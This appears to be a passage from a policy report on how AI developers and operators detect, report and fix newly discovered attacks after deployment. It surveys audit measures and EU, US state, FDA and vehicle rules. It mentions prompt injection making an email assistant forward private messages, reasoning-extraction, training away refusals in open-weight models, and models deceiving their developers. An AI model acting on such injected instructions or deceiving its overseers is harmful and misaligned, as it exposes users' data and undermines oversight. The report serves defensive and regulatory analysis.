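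If the developer hosts every version of a model, a new filter in front of all the versions can protect every customer, but a retrained model protects only the customers who switch to it. Suppose that 70% of customers switch one day after an attack begins, 20% after 30 days and 10% after 90 days. The average customer is exposed for 15.7 days, although the developer could truthfully report that it had a fix within one day. Old versions can also make an update riskier. Converge Digest's *Cloudflare Outage on December 5 Hits 28% of Global HTTP Traffic* (2025) reports that the outage affected customers whose traffic went through an older version of Cloudflare's software.

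Sometimes the developer delays the change for existing customers. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic blocked a technique for extracting the model's reasoning, but only for API accounts created on or after the release date. Existing accounts will get the change with future models. This avoids breaking customers' software, but anyone who already had an account can keep using the technique for now.

### What an auditor can ask for

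Four measures give an auditor a reasonable picture of how well an operator responds to new attacks:

| Measure | Evidence to request | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure window | The first use found in old logs, and the date when the fix covered 95% of traffic | Counting from the day of discovery leaves out the time when nobody had noticed |
| Repeat incidents | The share of incidents that used a method the operator had recorded as fixed | Poor monitoring also produces a low figure |
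| Success of variants after the fix | Attempts and successes by independent testers, at release and a month later | A fixed list of variants says little about adaptive attackers |
| Harmless requests blocked | The rate on live traffic before and after, overall and for the groups most affected | A change in the rules can make the two figures incomparable |

The auditor should ask for all four together, because an operator can improve some of them at the expense of others. For example, blocking every request about biology would stop most variants of a biological jailbreak, but it would also block legitimate requests from biologists. The overall false positive rate could still be low if biologists are only a small share of users.

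Most operators will have too few serious incidents to estimate a repeat rate precisely. If one of five incidents is a repeat, the observed rate is 20%, but the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 72%. The auditor would learn more from reading the five incident reports.

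## Legal duties, and systems that cannot be changed quickly

Several laws now set deadlines for companies that discover an attack on their AI systems. Most of these deadlines are for reporting the attack to the authorities, and many apply only after it has done serious harm. Very few rules set a deadline for blocking the attack. For medical devices and cars, the law can slow the fix, because a regulator may have to approve the updated system first. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and its developer can't update those copies.

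### High-risk systems under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or analyses medical scans. Article 15 requires these systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to change their behaviour. It calls for measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks including poisoning and adversarial examples. Under Article 72, the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) must collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use.

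The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave providers more time to prepare by postponing the original Act's high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, including medical devices. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027, three months before the first of these deadlines, to publish guidance on monitoring plans.

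According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, the duty to report serious incidents began on 2 August 2026, and the new regulation did not move that date. But the duty covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them don't apply until December 2027, so it seems that nobody has to file these reports before then.

Providers will have to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, within ten days if somebody died, and within two if it seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition of a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure. The Commission's draft guidance treats misclassifications and large drops in accuracy as possible malfunctions,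 according to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*. A researcher who fools a scan classifier has therefore probably found a malfunction, but it is a serious incident only if it leads to one of the listed harms.

Article 20 is more useful when an attack has not hurt anyone. A provider with reason to think its system no longer meets the Act's requirements must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also inform the authorities. A new attack could show that a system is no longer robust enough, but Article 15 requires only an "appropriate" level of robustness, so it is unclear how successful an attack has to be before Article 20 applies.

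Under Article 73, a provider investigating a serious incident must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The provider may send an incomplete report first and a full one later, so this need not delay an urgent fix by much. It should still save a copy of the old version before changing anything.

### General-purpose models and a new ban

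Chatbot developers have other duties under the AI Act. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that includes the most powerful ones. Providers of these models must test them against attacks, reduce systemic risks and protect the models from theft. They must also report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). A harmless jailbreak would not normally be a serious incident, but if it showed that a safeguard against a systemic risk had failed, the provider would still have to deal with the risk.

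The clearest duty to fix a reported jailbreak comes from an EU ban that took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, if that is their purpose or a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Providers must have reasonable measures to prevent such output and "to correct observed or reported misuse". According to the regulation's preamble, this includes misuse by users who get around the safeguards. A provider might be excused for not foreseeing a new technique, but not for ignoring a report of it. No comparable rule covers jailbreaks for cyberattacks.

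### Twenty-four hours under the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act applies to software and connected devices sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities through the Single Reporting Platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation and a fuller notification within 72 hours.

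Suppose criminals use hidden instructions to make the assistant in an email app forward private messages, and the manufacturer finds out at 9 a.m. on Monday. The early warning is due by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and the notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. A final report is due 14 days after a fix or other mitigation becomes available, but the reporting rules don't limit how long the fix may take. From December 2027 manufacturers must also fix vulnerabilities without delay, normally for at least five years. They may limit fixes to the latest version if users can move to it free of charge and without other costs.

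A vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. A researcher's demonstration on a test account doesn't meet that definition, but anyone may report a vulnerability voluntarily. Manufacturers must also report severe security incidents, including events "capable of" compromising important data or functions. An attack that got into the email assistant but stole nothing could therefore be reportable.

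The law fits jailbreaks less well, because a user who gets forbidden advice from a chatbot has permission to use the service, though not for that purpose. It is also unclear how far the Act applies to a chatbot offered only as a website, since it covers online services mainly when a product needs them in order to work.

### State laws in the US

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

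The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm. Stolen or altered model weights and loss of control count only if they cause death or bodily injury. The third kind is harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The fourth, which requires no actual harm, is a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A jailbreak alone doesn't qualify, even a universal one, so on the public evidence, the jailbreak behind the June 2026 export-control order against Claude Fable 5 would not have been reportable.

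SB 53 may do more through another provision, which requires developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and how it applies safeguards against catastrophic risks. If a company promised in its framework to block severe jailbreaks within a week, the state could enforce that promise, though the law doesn't require companies to make one.

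New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that developers will have 72 hours to report an incident and must do so if they reasonably believe one has occurred, whereas California requires a report only when one definitely has. New York otherwise follows California closely. The two laws define catastrophic risk identically, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, so New York doesn't seem to set a lower threshold for harm.

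Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as Morrison Foerster explained in July 2026. The audits do not start until 2028. An auditor could notice that a company repeatedly takes months to fix serious jailbreaks, even if none of them has caused a reportable incident.

| Law | Reporting deadline | Does it cover a new attack that has done no harm? |
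|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days, or 10 or 2 for the gravest incidents | Not as a serious incident, but Article 20 may require a correction and a report |
| AI Act, models with systemic risk | Without undue delay | Usually not for reporting, but the provider must still reduce systemic risks |
| Cyber Resilience Act | 24 hours, then 72 hours | Yes if a malicious actor has used it, and possibly if it caused a severe incident; otherwise reporting is voluntary |
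| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | No, unless the model deceives its developer in a dangerous way |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger | Apparently the same as California |

### Builders and deployers

Many AI products involve at least three companies. For example, one company trains a general-purpose model, another builds a recruitment tool on it, and an employer uses the tool. Under the AI Act, the recruitment company is the provider and has most of the duties. The employer, as the "deployer", must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the tool, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and stop using the tool if it seems to present a risk. It must also tell the provider about serious incidents. The employer is often the first to see odd results, but only the provider or the model's developer can retrain anything,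 so delays in reporting problems lengthen the exposure window.

An employer can become a provider by putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or using an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose. In these cases, the 2026 amendments require the original provider to share technical documentation, describe "known limitations and failure modes" and give the new provider access for testing. The original provider does not have to do any of this if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A hospital that builds a triage tool on a general chatbot should check the chatbot provider's terms for such a clause before relying on that help.

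The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to have written agreements with their suppliers about information and technical access. Those agreements don't have to set a deadline, in hours, for a supplier to warn of a new attack, or specify who may switch the system off at night. A customer would benefit from adding both. The California and New York laws put their reporting duties on the model's developer, not on businesses that only use the model.

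### When fixing an old system brings new duties

High-risk systems already on the EU market when the new requirements start to apply are mostly exempt, but they lose the exemption if their design changes significantly. Retraining an exempt system against a new attack might therefore make it subject to all the requirements, including a formal assessment. The regulation doesn't specify whether such retraining counts as a significant change. Putting a filter in front of the system seems less likely to count. Still, providers have some reason to leave an exempt system vulnerable, contrary to the law's purpose.

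### Medical devices

In the US, a manufacturer that significantly changes a medical device usually needs a new decision from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). For the most common type of application, the FDA aims to decide within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the manufacturer. Changes that only strengthen security normally don't need an application, but retraining a diagnostic model may need one because it can change diagnoses even when there has been no attack.

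In 2022, Congress created a way to avoid the wait. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its original application. The plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assesses their risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes later without seeking authorisation again.

This works well for attacks of a known type. A plan for a chest X-ray classifier could allow retraining on altered images if the new version performs at least as well as the old one on a fixed set of ordinary scans. It works less well for unforeseen attacks, because the FDA expects the plan to describe specific changes that the manufacturer can test. A plan to retrain against any new attack would probably be too vague. A manufacturer could instead describe the kind of repair, such as adding newly found alterations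 to the training images, without specifying the alterations in advance.

Until the fix is ready, the hospital can have a radiologist read every scan, accept only images that come directly from the scanner, or restrict the software to cases where an error would do little damage. If a hospital takes 200 scans a day and each extra reading takes five minutes, radiologists would spend about 17 more hours a day reading scans. That adds up to 500 hours if the fix takes 30 days under an approved plan, and 2,000 hours if it takes 120 days, as it might without a plan.

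FDA guidance from 2016 also gives a rough timetable for serious security flaws that have caused no known deaths or serious injuries. If the manufacturer warns customers and identifies a stopgap within 30 days, distributes a fix within 60 days and belongs to an information-sharing organisation, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the usual duty to report the correction. The guidance isn't binding, but it comes closer than any of the laws in the table to setting a deadline for fixing a flaw before an attack hurts anyone.

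### Vehicles

The AI Act leaves cars almost entirely to vehicle law, and the Cyber Resilience Act excludes them. Two United Nations regulations cover much of what these laws leave out, in the EU and many other countries but not in the US. Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to monitor their vehicles for cyberattacks, including vehicles already on the road, and to deal with threats within a "reasonable timeframe". Manufacturers must also report their monitoring results to the approval authority at least once a year. These duties are fairly clear for attacks on conventional software, but it is less clear whether they cover a sticker that makes a camera misread a road sign, since the attacker never touches the car's electronics.

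Under Regulation 156, a manufacturer must determine before releasing a software update whether it affects a system that the authorities have approved, such as braking or steering. If it does, the manufacturer may need to have that approval extended before release. The car must also be able to return to the old version or enter a safe state if an update fails. The additional checks are easy to justify because a faulty update to emergency braking could kill people, whereas a faulty chatbot filter blocks harmless questions for a few hours.

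The manufacturer can meanwhile disable the affected feature, or limit it to certain roads, speeds or weather and ask drivers to take over elsewhere. It can also have the car check the camera's reading against a map or radar before acting. Extra sensors help only if the car already has them, because fitting new ones means bringing every car to a garage. Most of these stopgaps are software changes too, so a manufacturer should seek approval for a restricted mode before it needs one.

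### Open-weight models

When a developer releases a model's weights, it can publish a safer version later but can't withdraw the copies people have already downloaded, which may remain vulnerable indefinitely. Attackers can also study the weights and perfect an attack on their own computers, where no monitor can detect their attempts.

A business that runs such a model for customers can still protect it by adding a separate filter, as Peng and colleagues did with two small open models, and by restricting the model's tools and permissions. These defences work because the business controls the computer running the model and wants the attack to fail.

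They do not stop somebody who runs a private copy in order to misuse it, since that person can leave out the filter and train away the model's refusals. Defenders then have to protect whatever the attacker would need or target next, for example by patching vulnerable software or screening orders for synthetic DNA. The preamble to the EU's rule on intimate images partly allows for this by calling for corrective measures that are reasonable given how the provider released the system, and it mentions open-source releases specifically. A developer has full control over the most dangerous capabilities only until it releases the weights.

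### What official guidance adds

Guidance is more specific than the law about daily operation, but mostly avoids numbers.

| Guidance | What it asks for after release | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and its partners (2023) | Monitoring of behaviour and inputs, secure updates, sharing of lessons | How quickly to respond, and how many missed attacks are acceptable |
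| ETSI EN 304 223, a European standard for AI security | Logs, security updates, fresh tests after major updates, and a contingency plan where updating is impossible | How long a system may rely on the contingency plan |
| The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (2023) | Procedures for previously unknown risks, and a way to switch the system off | When a new attack is serious enough to use it |

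The US framework addresses unforeseen attacks most directly, because it calls for organisations to prepare for risks they haven't identified. The European standard is clearer about responsibilities. Developers supply updates and tell operators about them, and operators pass them on to users. The standard grew out of a 2025 UK code of practice, which required logging but only recommended analysing the logs. Leaving analysis optional seems a mistake, because nobody will find an unforeseen attack in the logs without reading them.

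RAND's list of controls has the same gap. It recommends regular security assessments after deployment and a review of every change to data, code and settings, but doesn't define "regular". This may be partly because researchers long paid little attention to security after deployment. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024) identified 100 publications on the subject, only seven of which specifically covered distribution and maintenance.

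An operator could follow all of this guidance and still take six months to stop a serious attack. It therefore has to set its own deadlines, such as two days to contain a critical attack and two weeks to fix it, and decide in advance what to switch off if it misses them.
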